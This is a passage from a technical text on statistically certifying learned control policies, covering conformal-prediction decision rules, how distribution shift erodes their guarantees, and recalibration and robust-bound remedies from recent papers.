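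The program searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and those where it fails. It mostly tests conditions near the estimated boundary, where its estimate is uncertain, and conditions that are likely to occur in use. This took 152 simulated runs per policy, while two competing methods needed 280 and 320.

A separate network turns the results into a predicted risk p. The true label comes from fresh runs under expected conditions, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them. The program then calibrates the network on 500 other policies whose labels it knows. Each safe policy gets an error score of 0 and each unsafe one gets 1 − p. Let q be the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. The decision rule is:

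- deploy the policy if p + q is at most 0.05;
- reject it if p is above 0.05;
- otherwise abstain and use a conventional controller.

The rule applies conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of errors in past cases to bound the error in a new one. An unsafe policy that the program deploys has a p of at most 0.05 − q, so its error score is at least 0.95 + q, which is above q. At most 10% of policies from the same pool have a score above q, so the program deploys an unsafe policy in at most 10% of cases.

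In the tests, the program had an unsafe deployment rate of 4.4% and reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. The best competing method had an unsafe deployment rate of 8.6% and reached a definite decision for 79.8% of policies.

The 10% bound applies to policies drawn from a pool, here about 500 training runs with 18 combinations of settings and different random seeds. It gives no probability for a particular policy or state. The 10% is out of all the policies examined, so if the program deployed only a fifth of them, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the bound. A deployed policy that counts as safe may still fail in up to 5% of the expected conditions.

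### When use differs from the test

A statistical guarantee holds for the distribution used in the test. Suppose a test with evenly spread start states shows that at most 0.1% of runs fail. If no start state is more than 100 times as likely in use as in the test, at most 10% of runs in use fail. If the machine starts from states that the test could never have drawn, the test gives no limit on the failure rate. The factor of 100 plays the same role as the distribution mismatch coefficient does in training.

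Jang and colleagues measured how quickly their result weakens:

| Conditions in use | Unsafe deployments |
|---|---|
| As expected | 4.4% |
| Shifted by 10% | 7.2% |
| Shifted by 30% | 19.4% |
| Shifted by 30%, with continual recalibration | 9.2% |
| A different industrial process | 12–15% |

The 10% bound fails at a shift of 30% unless the engineers recalibrate, which requires fresh data from the new conditions.

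Changing the policy also shifts the distribution of visited states, even if the start states and disturbances stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a controller relies on a statistical bound on its model's error. The state x is safe while it is at least zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

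Suppose the test runs start between 0 and 1 and apply u = −1 for one unit of time. The state rises in every run, so all of them are safe, and in 90% of them the model's error stays below about 6.2. The engineer then designs a controller that allows for an error of 6.2. With a typical setting, the controller must choose u ≥ 6.2 − x to keep the state from falling below zero. Because the true effect of u is the reverse of what the model predicts, the state falls at a rate of more than 5 and leaves the safe set within 0.2 units of time in every run. The model's error under the new controller is above 10, so the bound of 6.2 no longer applies.

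To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the policy in stages. After each stage they collect new runs with the current policy and recalculate the bound, allowing for how much the next change could increase the error. The guarantee then carries over from stage to stage. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) addresses differences in the disturbances between training and use. It seeks guarantees from a limited number of samples that hold despite such differences, and it measures the difference by how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

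An engineer can also keep proved and tested claims separate. Malik and colleagues build their estimated region in two layers. A verifier proves that every state in the inner layer converges, so this claim holds for any distribution of start states. They check the outer layer only on samples, with a statistical limit on how much the tests could have missed. If the machine is used in new conditions, the outer layer needs new tests, but the inner layer's proof still holds as long as the machine's equations and the controller stay the same.
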